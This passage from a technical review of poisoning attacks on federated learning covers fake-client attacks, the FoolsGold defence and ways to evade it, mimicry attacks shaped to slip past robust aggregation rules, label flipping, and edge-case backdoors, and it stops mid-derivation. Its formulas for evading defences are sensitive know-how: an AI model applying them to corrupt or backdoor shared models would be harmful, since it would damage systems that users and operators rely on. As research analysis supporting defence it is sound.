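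PoisonedFL also did more damage than any of the seven older attacks in 32 of 40 combinations of dataset and defence, even though five of the seven had access to every genuine client's update. But such severe damage is easy to notice, and a company won't release a model that it finds misreads nine digits in ten. The attacker can therefore sabotage the training but doesn't gain hidden influence over a working product.

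Fake clients may also be able to create a substitute for honest data. Xie and colleagues reconstructed approximate training images from the models the server sent out in the first 40 rounds. A classifier trained on these images misclassified only 9.9% of real MNIST digits. Older attacks that need honest data could run on the substitutes, but they usually did less damage than when they had access to genuine clients' models.

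### Penalising clients that are too alike

Fakes that one attacker controls all serve the same goal, so their updates tend to resemble one another. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, built a defence called FoolsGold on this observation. Krum and FLAME treat closeness to other updates as evidence of honesty, whereas FoolsGold lowers the weight of clients whose updates are too close. It works as follows:

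1. The server adds up all the updates that each client has sent since training began. Random differences between rounds partly cancel out in this running total.
2. It computes the cosine similarity between every pair of totals, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It can give more weight to the parameters that matter most to the model's output.
3. It notes each client's highest similarity to any other client, v_i.
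4. It "pardons" clients that resemble a fake by accident. If client j has a higher v than client i, the server multiplies client i's similarity to j by v_i / v_j.
5. It subtracts each client's highest remaining similarity from 1 to get a weight, α_i, and divides all the weights by the largest, so that at least one client keeps its full influence.
6. It pushes the weights towards 0 and 1 with the formula below, and cuts off anything outside that range.

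$$\alpha_i \leftarrow \kappa\left(\ln\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i} + 0.5\right)$$

The server then multiplies each update by its client's weight and adds up the results. The setting κ controls how sharply the formula separates the clients, and Fung and colleagues set it to 1.

Suppose clients A and B are honest and clients C and D are fakes. B's data happens to make its updates somewhat similar to those from C and D.

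| Client | Highest similarity | After pardoning | Weight after step 5 | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10, to C | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1 |
| B | 0.60, to C | 0.37 | 0.64 | 1 |
| C | 0.98, to D | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 |
| D | 0.98, to C | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 |

Without pardoning, client B's final weight would be only 0.28. Step 6 matters when there are many fakes, because 990 fakes that each kept a weight of 0.02 would together have about twice the influence of ten honest clients.

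To test FoolsGold, Fung and colleagues gave each of ten honest clients all the images of one MNIST digit, then added fake clients that trained on images of ones labelled as sevens. Under plain averaging, the model misclassified 35.9% of ones as sevens with one fake and 96.2% with two. Accuracy on the other digits fell only from 90.2% to 88.8%. Two fakes among twelve clients were enough because only one honest client had any ones, and a targeted attack needs to outweigh only the honest clients whose data would correct the error.

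FoolsGold largely stopped this attack, even with 990 fake clients and only ten honest ones. When Fung and colleagues removed step 6, the same attack succeeded. Multi-Krum failed when fakes made up more than about a third of the clients, even though it was given their exact number. FoolsGold doesn't need that number, and a larger group of fakes gives it more evidence of similarity.

The experiments used between 10 and 50 honest clients, far fewer than a phone network has. With 50 clients, the calculation took less than 1.5 seconds, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of clients. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) also found FoolsGold much more resistant to Sybils than plain averaging, but noted that a central server needs more memory as more participants join.

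### How attackers escape FoolsGold

FoolsGold looks for clients whose updates resemble each other, so it cannot distinguish a lone attacker from an honest client with unusual data. Fung and colleagues suggest adding Multi-Krum, set to expect one attacker. In their test, the combination stopped a lone attacker and a group of five fakes at the same time, which neither defence could do alone. But the combination still has Multi-Krum's weakness on non-IID data.

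An attacker with several fake clients can make their updates look different. Suppose the malicious update is (1, 0). One fake sends (1, 3) and another sends (1, −3). The cosine similarity between these updates is −0.8, so they look like opposites, but they add up to (2, 0), the same as two undisguised fakes would have contributed. This trick defeated FoolsGold on MNIST when FoolsGold compared all parameters. The trick failed when FoolsGold compared only the most important tenth or fewer, because the attacker had hidden the differences in parameters that hardly affect the result. But when FoolsGold compared only 1% of the parameters, honest clients began to look alike too, and the model became less accurate.

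Fakes can also take turns. In another attack by Fung and colleagues, the attacker calculates how similar the fakes have become and has them send harmless noise until the similarity drops. With a strict limit on similarity, the attacker needed at least ten fakes for every honest client with data on the targeted class, compared with just over one under plain averaging. Fung and colleagues present this as a difficult trade-off for the attacker, who doesn't know how many honest clients there are. But if fakes are very easy to create, the attacker can make far more than they are likely to need.

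Xie and colleagues tested a related detector that looks for clients whose updates lie unusually close together. It easily caught PoisonedFL, because all the fakes send the same update. They then added random noise about 1.2 times as long as the update, different for each fake. The detector failed, and the model got about 90% of CIFAR-10 images wrong. Noise of that length lowers the cosine similarity between two fakes' updates from 1 to about 0.41. Xie and colleagues did not test FoolsGold, which might still catch the fakes if the noise changed every round and averaged out in the running totals. The attacker could avoid that by keeping each fake's noise the same in every round.

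Honest clients sometimes add noise too, because differential privacy often requires it. *Mitigating Sybil Attacks on Differential Privacy based Federated Learning* (2020) reports that Sybils are then difficult to detect.

FoolsGold can also penalise honest clients for having similar data. Two clinics that share many patients might send updates with a similarity of 0.95. If the other clients are much more varied, FoolsGold gives both clinics a weight of 0, and the model learns nothing from either. Pardoning doesn't help because the clinics have equally high scores. In one test on network traffic records, FoolsGold penalised an honest client as if it had colluded with a lone attacker, so the model became worse at recognising that client's data.

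Fung and colleagues found that this was less of a problem when all clients drew their data from the same pool. Random variation in training kept honest updates different enough from one another, and the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time in every mixture of shared and separate data they tried on two image datasets. But a low attack rate doesn't show that FoolsGold treated every honest client fairly. Small groups of clients with nearly identical data in an otherwise varied population are probably most at risk of unfair treatment.

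### How many attackers are realistic

Shejwalkar and colleagues think most papers assume far too many attackers, and they put the realistic limit for model poisoning at 0.01% of clients. At that share, the accuracy of plain averaging fell from 86.6% to 82.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 85.4% to 76.4% on Purchase. Data poisoning by 0.1% of clients lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 points on Purchase.

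Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that simple defences, such as limiting the length of updates, protect real systems as well as elaborate ones do. The elaborate rules can also reduce accuracy when there is no attack. With 1,000 clients, Krum reached 46.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 86.6% for plain averaging. Shejwalkar and colleagues also report that plain averaging was the only rule that deployed systems used at the time.

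Cao and Gong agree that compromising phones is expensive, but argue that an attacker can use fake ones instead. Free software can imitate an Android phone on an ordinary computer, and one computer can run many copies. The attacker controls each copy completely and doesn't have to evade an owner's anti-malware software. Xie and colleagues use the same argument to justify PoisonedFL. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) places fake clients at one end of a range of attackers ordered by cost and impact, because they require the least knowledge and ability.

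Cao and Gong also object that plain averaging is not robust even when attackers are rare. If the server selects a compromised client near the end of training, there may be no time to repair the damage. If the server selects 50 clients per round and one client in ten thousand is compromised, the chance of selecting one in the last ten rounds is about 5%. But an operator could test the final model and return to an earlier version if it had become worse. The objection therefore seems stronger against the robustness of averaging itself than against the safety of a well-run system.

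The replies are also less convincing for very large systems. Ten fake clients ruined plain averaging in Cao and Gong's simulation because it had only 1,000 genuine clients. The same proportion of Gboard's billion installations would be ten million fakes, which would be expensive to run even with free software. An app with a few thousand users and open registration seems much more exposed.

The disagreement is mostly about whether the system can keep fakes out. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that it can, while MPAF and PoisonedFL assume that it cannot. That depends on each system's identity checks, such as requiring each phone to supply a hardware-signed statement that it is genuine. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that fakes are harder to insert into cross-silo systems, where banks and hospitals often verify one another before training together.

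Both sides rely on simulations with benchmark datasets and on estimates of what an attack would cost. Neither side tested an attack on a deployed system, and their experiments cannot show whether anyone has poisoned one.

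## Malicious updates shaped to look like honest ones

An attacker with enough clients, fake or real, still has to send updates that the server will use. PoisonedFL does this by trial and error, shrinking its updates whenever they seem to have no effect. In a mimicry attack, the attacker calculates how unusual an update can be before the server discards or discounts it, then sends the most harmful update within that limit. If R is the set of updates that the defence accepts and f of the n clients are malicious, the attacker's problem is:

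$$\max_{\Delta_m \in R}\ \text{damage}\big(A(\underbrace{\Delta_m, \dots, \Delta_m}_{f},\, \Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_{n-f})\big)$$

Here Δ_m is the malicious update, the other updates are honest, and A is the server's combined update. The damage is usually how far A moves in a direction that makes the model worse. A crude attack, such as sending −5 when the honest clients send about 1, does not stay within the limit R. But the server cannot make R very small, because honest updates differ from one another and it has to accept most of them.

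Most mimicry attacks simplify the problem by starting at the average honest update, μ, and moving a distance γ in a harmful direction, p:

$$\Delta_m = \mu + \gamma\, p$$

*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) expresses two of the best-known attacks, A Little Is Enough and inner-product manipulation, in this form. Mimicry attacks differ mainly in their direction, their limit on γ, and how much the attacker must know about the honest clients.

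### A Little Is Enough

Early research on defences assumed that an attacker has to change at least some parameters by a large amount to do harm. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, showed that small changes to many parameters can do as well. Their attack measures "small" in standard deviations. For each parameter j, the attacker estimates the average μ_j and the standard deviation σ_j of the honest values, and every malicious client sends

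$$\Delta_m[j] = \mu_j + z\,\sigma_j$$

The attacker wants z to be as large as possible without the malicious values standing out. To find the limit, suppose the server takes the median of 50 clients, 24 of them malicious. A majority is 26, so the attacker needs two honest clients to send values further from the average than the malicious one. Sorted by size, the list then has 24 honest values, 24 malicious values and the two extreme honest values. The 25th and 26th values are both malicious, so the median is the value the attacker sent.

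The attacker therefore needs a z that leaves 24 of the 26 honest values on the near side, which is a share of 24/26, or 0.923. Assuming that honest values follow a normal distribution, 92.3% of them lie below the average plus 1.43 standard deviations, so z is about 1.43. The general formula, as Zhang and colleagues use it in their benchmark, is

$$z_{\max} = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{n - \lfloor n/2 + 1 \rfloor}{n - f}\right)$$

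where Φ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given number of standard deviations.

In the first version of their paper, Baruch and colleagues work through the same case but get 1.75, because they divide by all 50 clients (48/50 = 0.96). Dividing by the 26 honest clients makes more sense, since only their values follow the distribution. At 1.75, the attacker could expect about one honest value to lie further out than its own, but it needs two.

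Even z = 1.43 doesn't guarantee success. It gives two such honest values on average, but the number varies between parameters. The chance of getting at least two for any one parameter is about 60%, compared with 93% if the attacker settles for z = 1. In their experiments, Baruch and colleagues used a z of at most 1.5, to allow for errors in the estimates.

The attack moves the median towards the edge of the range of honest values for nearly every parameter at once, and does so again in the next round. This does not break the median's guarantee, which is only that the result lies within that range.

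Krum fails for a related reason. If honest clients' values vary independently, the squared distance between two honest updates averages 2σ_j² for each parameter, while the squared distance between an honest update and the malicious one averages (1 + z²)σ_j². When z is below 1, the malicious update is closer to the honest updates than they are to one another. The malicious clients also send identical updates, so the distance between those updates is zero. Bulyan fails because it uses Krum to choose the updates that it then trims. Krum may keep every malicious update while discarding honest ones, so if a quarter of all clients are malicious, they can make up nearly half of those that remain.

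The attacker can estimate the average and spread of honest updates from its own clients' data, so it doesn't need to see any honest client's update or know the server's aggregation rule. This works best when the data is IID.

Baruch and colleagues first measured the harm from such small shifts by having every client add them, with no defence. A shift of half a standard deviation reduced a small CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 59.6% to 28.4%, but an MNIST network's accuracy fell only from 96.1% to 89.0%. They suggest that clients' updates differ more on the harder task, so a standard deviation is a larger change there.

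They then made a fifth of the clients malicious and set z to 1. On CIFAR-10, the model lost 66% of its accuracy under Krum, 52% under Bulyan, 45% under the trimmed mean and 28% under plain averaging. Under Krum, it lost a third of its accuracy even when only 5% of clients were malicious. Plain averaging did best because it dilutes the malicious updates. If 24% of clients shift their updates by 1.5 standard deviations, the average shifts by only 0.36 standard deviations. This advantage is little help when the server has to choose a rule in advance, because an attacker could use one client for a crude attack on averaging and the rest for this attack.

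An attacker can also hide a backdoor within the same limits. The attacker trains a model to respond to a trigger, penalises any parameter that strays too far from the honest average, and reduces any deviations that are still too large. Baruch and colleagues allowed only 0.2 standard deviations. On CIFAR-10, the trigger then worked on 81% to 95% of images under the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 59.6% to between 52% and 56%. On MNIST, the trigger worked almost every time, and accuracy fell by less than one point. Plain averaging again resisted the attack better. The trigger worked on only 7% of images on CIFAR-10 and 37% on MNIST, but the MNIST figure rose to 100% when the attacker used a larger deviation.

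The attack works only if the variance between honest clients' gradients is high enough, as the abstract of the final version of *A Little Is Enough* states. In their summary, the NeurIPS (2019) reviewers asked for a clearer description of the setting, because some of the defeated defences might still be robust in the setting they were designed for. Krum's original proof, for example, assumes that honest gradients vary little compared with their length, so it can be correct and still not apply to a real system where they vary more.

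### Inner-product manipulation

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, explained why that assumption tends to fail. The guarantees for the median and Krum limit the distance between the combined gradient and the true one. But whether the model improves depends on direction. If g is the true gradient, the combined gradient A has to satisfy

$$\langle g, A \rangle \ge 0$$

The left-hand side is the inner product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. It is negative when the vectors are more than 90 degrees apart, in which case a small step makes the model worse.

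Early in training, a limit on distance also protects the gradient's direction. If the true gradient is 1.0 and the combined gradient is within 0.2 of it, both are positive. The direction becomes easier to reverse as the model approaches its best state, because the true gradient shrinks towards zero while the random differences between clients' data remain. Once the true gradient is 0.1, an error of 0.2 can make the combined gradient −0.1.

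The attacker exploits this by sending a negative multiple of the honest average:

$$\Delta_m = -\varepsilon\, \mu$$

The attacker should use a large ε against the median. Suppose three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two malicious clients send −4 and −2. The median is −0.1, which came from an honest client but has the opposite sign to the honest average. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta proved that such a reversal is possible when malicious clients number one fewer than honest ones and the true gradient is small compared with the honest clients' spread. With 12 malicious clients among 25, the true gradient has to be below about 0.29 standard deviations in every parameter.

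Krum would reject a value like −4, so ε has to be small. In another of their examples, six honest clients send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three malicious clients all send −0.1. Each client's score is the sum of its squared distances to its four nearest neighbours. For a malicious client, these are the other two malicious clients, at distance zero, and the honest clients at 0 and 0.02, which gives a score of 0.0244. The lowest honest score is 0.0304, so Krum selects −0.1 even though the honest clients average about 0.22.

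They tested both versions on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, 12 of them malicious for the median and 11 for Krum. The median failed whenever ε was positive, and training stalled even when the malicious clients sent only zeros. Krum failed when ε was small or equal to 1, but it stopped the attack when ε was large. The attacker could read every honest gradient and had to know which rule was in use to choose a suitable ε. The numbers of malicious clients were also the highest that each rule is meant to tolerate, so the tests don't show what a few attackers could do.

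Earlier tests missed these weaknesses because they used the wrong attacks. Krum's designers sent the opposite of the honest gradient but made it very long, and Krum handles very long updates well. The median's designers used label flipping, which probably put malicious values on both sides of the honest ones, where they partly cancelled out.

### The Fang attacks

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, aimed their attacks directly at the server's rule. In each round, the attacker predicts whether each parameter would rise or fall without an attack, and tries to push it as far as possible the other way. If s_j is +1 for a parameter that would rise and −1 for one that would fall, the attacker maximises

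$$\sum_j s_j\,\big(w[j] - w'[j]\big)$$

where w is the model that the server would have produced without the attack and w′ is the one it produces with it. The effects build up over the rounds until the model is far from where honest training would have taken it.

The solution depends on the aggregation rule. Against Krum, the attacker moves every parameter backwards by the same amount and looks for the largest amount at which Krum would still select the malicious model. Zhang and colleagues explain that if no amount works, the attacker adds more crafted models. These improve each other's scores because they count as near neighbours. Against the trimmed mean, a good strategy is to place many values at the wrong end of the honest range, so that the server trims honest values from the other end.

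An attacker could know the aggregation rule, because a company might publish it to earn users' trust. An attacker who doesn't know the rule can design an attack for one rule and hope it works on the one in use. Fang and colleagues found that this succeeds to varying degrees. For example, attacks designed for Krum also work on Bulyan. They also distinguish an attacker with full knowledge, who sees every client's data and model, from one with partial knowledge, who sees only those of the clients it controls. They use full knowledge to measure the worst case, since real attackers will rarely have it.

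The attacks substantially raised error rates on four datasets. A neural network trained on MNIST with Krum misclassified 11% of digits without an attack and 75% with one. Label flipping and a more sophisticated form of data poisoning had limited success against the same aggregation rules.

This did not contradict the proofs behind the median and trimmed mean, which show that the error shrinks at the best possible rate as clients get more data. Such proofs leave out constant factors. For example, if each client has N training examples, errors of 1/√N and 100/√N shrink at the same rate, but with 10,000 examples the first is 0.01 and the second is 1.

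Fang and colleagues also tried two defences that test models instead of comparing them with each other. The server removes the models that most increase either the error rate or the loss (a finer measure of error) on its own validation dataset. The loss-based version worked better. It stopped the attack designed for the trimmed mean but not the one designed for Krum. Like FLTrust, both defences need clean data that represents the clients.

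### Min-Max and Min-Sum

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr proposed two attacks in 2021 that don't depend on a particular rule. Instead of asking what the server would accept, the attacker uses the honest updates themselves as the standard. As *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering* (2021) states the condition for Min-Max, the malicious update may be no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other:

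$$\max_i \lVert \Delta_m - \Delta_i \rVert \le \max_{i,j} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert$$

Min-Sum limits the total instead. The squared distances from the malicious update to all the honest ones may add up to no more than the largest such sum for an honest client:

$$\sum_i \lVert \Delta_m - \Delta_i \rVert^2 \le \max_i \sum_j \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2$$

In both attacks, the attacker starts from the average of the honest updates, picks a direction and moves as far that way as the condition allows. The direction can be the reverse of the average, of its signs, or of the standard deviations.

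These conditions can leave the attacker a lot of room. For the three honest clients whose updates were (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the average is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and every pair of updates is about 1.41 apart. Min-Max lets the attacker send (−1/3, −1/3, −1/3), the opposite of the average. This is also about 1.41 from each honest update, so the distances alone give no reason to suspect it. Min-Sum is stricter here and lets each parameter go down only to about −0.14.

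The attacker must know the honest updates, or estimate them from its own clients, but doesn't need to know the aggregation rule. That makes the two attacks convenient for testing new defences. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, published in September 2026, still includes Min-Max, Min-Sum and A Little Is Enough among its test attacks.

An update that passes as honest may still do little harm. In the three-client example, plain averaging with the Min-Max update gives (1/6, 1/6, 1/6), so the model still moves the right way, but half as far. *FedReview* (2024) argues that such updates usually do little harm in practical federated learning, and finds both attacks ineffective even against a server with no defence. It points out that the attacks mostly amount to sending −λμ, where μ is the honest average and λ depends on how loose the condition is. If 20% of clients are malicious,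 λ has to exceed 4 before plain averaging moves the model backwards. According to *FedReview*, λ is too small for this when clients take many training steps before reporting, whereas earlier tests used single gradients or only a few steps.

Other evidence doesn't entirely support this. In the comparison below, from a paper that proposes a newer attack, clients made several passes over their data before sending updates. Under plain averaging, Min-Max and Min-Sum had little effect on MNIST, where error rates were below 5%, but they raised the error on CIFAR-10 to 52% and 90%. How well the attacks work seems to depend heavily on the task and the network.

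### BAPerturb

The newer attack is BAPerturb, which Zhao, Shi and colleagues presented in *Good Gradients Poison Your Model* (2026). They describe every defence as drawing a boundary around trusted updates. Multi-Krum and the median discard updates outside the boundary, while other rules give them less weight. The attacker looks for updates just inside the boundary.

The attacker needs a guess at the centre of the trusted region, and uses the last global update that the server sent out. This is cheaper than estimating the average of the current honest updates, because the server sends it to every client anyway. If Δ_c is that update, a malicious update has to satisfy two conditions:

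$$\cos(\Delta_m, \Delta_c) \ge \cos\theta_{\min}, \qquad \lVert \Delta_m - \Delta_c \rVert \ge M$$

The cosine condition keeps the update pointing roughly the same way as the model's recent progress, and the minimum distance M keeps it far enough from the centre to do harm. The attacker then reverses the signs of some parameters while staying within the permitted angle. If all parameters were the same size, reversing 10% of them would still leave a cosine similarity of 0.8. A test of overall direction can therefore pass an update that pushes many individual parameters the wrong way.

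The method has separate versions for defences that discard updates and defences that reduce their weight, so the attacker apparently has to know or guess which kind the server uses. The attacker also has to control fewer than half of the clients.

Zhao and colleagues simulated 1,000 clients for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 3,400 for Fashion-MNIST, with a tenth of them taking part in each round. They report the model's error rate (one minus its accuracy) as the attack's success rate, so even a failed attack scores above zero. The table gives some of their results on CIFAR-10. RoseAgg is a recent defence against colluding clients.

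| Rule | A Little Is Enough | Min-Max | Min-Sum | BAPerturb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 68.0% | 52.2% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 83.5% | 90.0% | 75.7% | 45.6% |
| Median | 73.6% | 11.4% | 74.6% | 83.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 73.0% | 71.7% | 73.4% | 90.0% |
| Bulyan | 64.5% | 85.0% | 83.5% | 90.0% |
| FoolsGold | 11.6% | 11.6% | 11.9% | 90.0% |
| FLAME | 14.8% | 15.2% | 15.1% | 17.9% |
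| RoseAgg | 39.0% | 32.2% | 42.2% | 19.9% |

BAPerturb raised the model's error to 90%, equivalent to random guessing, under several rules. One of these was FoolsGold, which had stopped the three older attacks. Those attacks usually send the same update from every malicious client, and FoolsGold is designed to detect that pattern. BAPerturb starts each malicious client from a different random point, which may be why FoolsGold doesn't stop it.

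FLAME and RoseAgg largely withstood BAPerturb. On MNIST, they kept the error below 2%, while it rose to 38% with the median and 87% with FoolsGold. But other attacks have succeeded against FLAME. PoisonedFL defeated it on MNIST, and in Zhao and colleagues' own tests, FedPerturb, an older attack that alters only a few well-chosen parameters, raised its error to 76.5% on CIFAR-10.

In the full comparison of 13 rules on three datasets, BAPerturb did the most damage in 22 of the 39 combinations and tied for the most in five. In the other 12, at least one of the six rival attacks did more. Against Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10, for example, all three older attacks in the table did much more damage.

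The comparison is also limited to three datasets of small images in at most a few dozen classes, and Zhao and colleagues chose the competing methods and their settings. They don't report what share of clients was malicious in the main comparison, so it is hard to judge how realistic the attacker was. Their description of the measure of how much clients' data differ is also the reverse of the usual one, which makes their results on non-IID data hard to interpret.

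### Statistical Mimicry

An attacker can also do very little harm in any one round and rely on repetition. Younesi, Kiss and colleagues (2025) devised an attack of this kind, Statistical Mimicry, in *FLARE*, a paper that mainly proposes a defence based on reputation scores. Each malicious client trains honestly on its own data and then sends

$$\Delta_m = (1-\alpha)\,\Delta_{\text{own}} + \alpha\,(\hat\mu + \epsilon) + \gamma\, d$$

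Here Δ_own is the client's honest update. The term in brackets is a synthetic update, made by adding random noise ε to an estimate of the honest average, and α, between 0.2 and 0.5, controls how much of it is mixed in. Only the last term, a small push in a fixed direction d, is meant to do harm.

Suppose an honest client's update to one parameter varies randomly by about 1 from round to round, and the attacker's push is 0.1 per round. A server that looks at only one round has almost no chance of noticing the push. But the random variations partly cancel out across rounds, while the pushes add up. After 100 rounds, the random variations typically sum to about 10, and so do the pushes. After 200 rounds, the random variations typically sum to about 14 and the pushes to 20.

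A server that keeps each client's history might eventually detect the drift, but this may take a long time. In Younesi and colleagues' experiments, the server picked 10 of 100 clients in each of 200 rounds, so each client took part in only 20 rounds on average. In the example, an attacker's pushes over 20 rounds would add up to 2, compared with random variations of about 4.5. Several attackers pushing in the same direction could move the model well before any one of them stood out.

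The attacker needs estimates of the honest average and spread, as in A Little Is Enough, but doesn't need to know the server's rule. Younesi and colleagues' results suggest, however, that the added subtlety makes the attack much weaker. They used the F1 score to measure how well their own defence identified malicious clients. This score combines the share of malicious clients found with the share of accusations that were correct, and a perfect score is 1. They also measured the final model's loss. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

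| Attack on the FLARE defence | F1: MNIST | F1: SVHN | F1: CIFAR-10 | Loss: MNIST | Loss: SVHN | Loss: CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.958 | 0.895 | 0.855 | 0.142 | 0.464 | 1.493 |
| Statistical Mimicry | 0.826 | 0.511 | 0.710 | 0.143 | 1.285 | 1.596 |
| A Little Is Enough | 0.863 | 0.226 | 0.293 | 0.287 | 2.156 | 3.847 |

Statistical Mimicry was slightly harder to detect on MNIST than the 2019 attack A Little Is Enough, but it did no measurable damage there. On the other two datasets, A Little Is Enough was harder to detect and much more damaging. Statistical Mimicry clearly harmed the model only on SVHN.

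The F1 scores call for some caution. When no clients are malicious, a detector cannot correctly flag any, so its F1 score should be zero or undefined. The 0.958 in the first row must therefore measure more than the detection of attackers. Younesi and colleagues also designed the attack and the defence, and chose the seven other methods they compared with FLARE. They did not include FoolsGold, although its running totals might reveal a drift that several clients share.

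### How the attacks compare

The table lists what each attack requires and where it worked. For Min-Max, Min-Sum and BAPerturb, the last two columns use Zhao and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Knowledge needed | Constraint respected | Defences defeated | Defences that held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Little Is Enough | Honest training results from the attacker's own clients | At most z standard deviations from the average in each parameter | Krum, Bulyan, trimmed mean | Plain averaging in part; FoolsGold and FLAME in later tests |
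| Inner-product manipulation | The honest average and the server's rule | For Krum, a short update close to the honest ones; for the median, fewer than half of the clients | Krum, median | Krum, if the malicious update is long |
| Fang attacks | The rule, or a guess at it; more effective with every honest update | The rule itself must accept the update | Krum; trimmed mean, median and Bulyan to varying degrees | Rejection by loss, but only against the trimmed-mean version |
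| Min-Max, Min-Sum | Honest updates, or an estimate of them | No further from honest updates than the most unusual honest client | Multi-Krum, Bulyan, trimmed mean | FoolsGold, FLAME |
| BAPerturb | The last global update and the kind of defence | A minimum cosine similarity to the last global update | Median, trimmed mean, Bulyan, FoolsGold | FLAME, RoseAgg |
| Statistical Mimicry | Estimates of the honest average and spread | Within the normal variation of a single round | None outright; FLARE weakened on SVHN | FLARE on MNIST and CIFAR-10 |

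Attackers have needed less information over time. *Fall of Empires* requires every honest gradient, while some later attacks need only an update that the server sends to all its clients. But the attacks have not become steadily more powerful, and A Little Is Enough still does more damage than its successors in several of the newest comparisons.

Most of these attacks also assume that the malicious clients pool what they know, so the server has a chance to catch them by looking for coordination. This method may not keep working, since *XFED* (2026) proposes an attack on robust rules in which the malicious clients don't collude.

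## Poisoning through training data alone

Mimicry attacks need a client that sends whatever numbers the attacker chooses. A data poisoner changes only the client's training data, not its software, so the client's update is a gradient computed correctly from false data.

Such an attack would pass a much stricter check than comparing updates, such as requiring every client to prove that it ran the right program without errors. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, point out that the attacker could even hand over the whole dataset and insist that it was honest. Nobody can disprove that claim for a task such as deciding which posts are abusive.

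Federated learning also makes data poisoning easier than it is when a company collects the data itself. A company may inspect its examples, so careful attackers use "clean-label" poisons, which carry labels that look right to a person. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) notes that attackers in federated learning don't need clean-label poisons, because the victim cannot see their data.

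### Label flipping

In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020), Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues tested label flipping on 50 simulated clients, each with an equal random share of CIFAR-10 or Fashion-MNIST. In each of 200 rounds, the server picked five clients, and each of them trained for one pass over its data. In one test, the malicious clients relabelled all their dog images as cats and then trained normally. They didn't need to know anything about the model or the other clients.

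Without an attack, the CIFAR-10 model reached 78.3% accuracy. When 40% of clients were malicious, the model no longer recognised any dogs, but an operator who watched only overall accuracy would have seen it fall by about four points, to 74.4%. With 10% malicious clients, the share of source-class images that the model recognised fell by about six points, while recognition of the eight classes not involved changed by at most 0.34 points in total.

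The attack can do more damage when it targets classes that the model rarely confuses. In four of six tests, relabelling airplanes as birds did more damage than relabelling dogs as cats, even though a clean model mistook only 16 airplanes for birds, compared with 200 dogs for cats.

The timing of the attack mattered more. When the malicious clients stopped after round 75, the model recovered, although in a few runs it needed another 50 to 100 rounds. When they started at round 75, the damage depended mostly on whether a malicious client took part in the last round. The final CIFAR-10 model recognised 57.5% of dogs if one did and 73.1% if none did. With five malicious clients among 50, the server picks at least one of them in the last round about 42% of the time.

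An attacker can improve the odds that its clients are selected by keeping them available. Gboard, for example, trains only on phones that are charging and connected to Wi-Fi, so a phone that is always plugged in is more likely to be chosen during the day, when fewer others qualify. In the simulations, attackers who controlled at least 10% of clients and made them more available lowered recognition of the source class by more than 20 points. An operator could avoid much of this damage by testing each class separately and releasing the model from a round in which every class tested well.

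Tolpegin and colleagues also propose a way to find the malicious clients. For each class, the server collects each client's changes to only the parameters that feed the model's output for that class. It does this over many rounds, then uses principal component analysis to compress each client's changes to two numbers. When plotted, the malicious updates formed a visibly separate cluster, even with only one malicious client among 50. However, all the clients had IID data. If clients' data differed, honest clients with no dogs in their data might form a cluster of their own.

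### Backdoors on rare inputs

A client that relabels dogs has to compete with every honest client that has correctly labelled dogs. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, avoid this competition by targeting inputs that honest clients rarely have. They call a set of examples "p-edge-case" if each input x in it satisfies

$$P(x) \le p$$

where P is the distribution of ordinary data and p is small. One of their examples is photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, labelled as trucks. CIFAR-10 contains airplanes but none from Southwest. They also used sevens from old Swedish church records, labelled as ones, and positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos, labelled as negative. Like other semantic backdoors, these need no added trigger.

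When Wang and colleagues gave honest clients half of the rare examples with correct labels, their attack became weaker but still worked fairly well. The attacker also has to mix rare and ordinary examples, because the model doesn't learn the backdoor if too few are rare, and the attack is also weak if all of them are. The attack worked well when somewhat more than half of the examples were rare.

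On CIFAR-10, with 200 clients and an attacker in every tenth round, this data-only attack got past both a limit on update length and RFA, a rule that picks the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Krum and Multi-Krum mostly stopped it, because training on the poisoned data tends to produce an unusually long update. On tweets, it got past Multi-Krum but not Krum. Wang and colleagues also built versions that got past every defence they tested, but these count as model poisoning because the attacker changes the training procedure to keep the update short.

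Krum kept out the backdoor, but it also excluded honest clients. Wang and colleagues gave ten honest clients correctly labelled photographs of Southwest planes, and Krum never selected any of them. Multi-Krum selected them only when several appeared in the same round. In another test, one honest client had 588 correctly labelled photographs of planes from the airline WOW. Krum excluded both this client and the attacker, so the model avoided the backdoor but remained poor at recognising WOW's planes.

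Wang and colleagues also argue that backdoors are hard to rule out in principle. Many models are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs with a small change e that makes the model give the wrong answer. Suppose a layer of the model has weights W and receives an input x. To plant a backdoor, the attacker needs new weights W′ that treat each rare input as if it contained the small change, so that W′x = W(x + e), and leave ordinary inputs alone, so that W′x = Wx. If the layer receives sufficiently distinct signals from all the examples, such weights exist, and they satisfy

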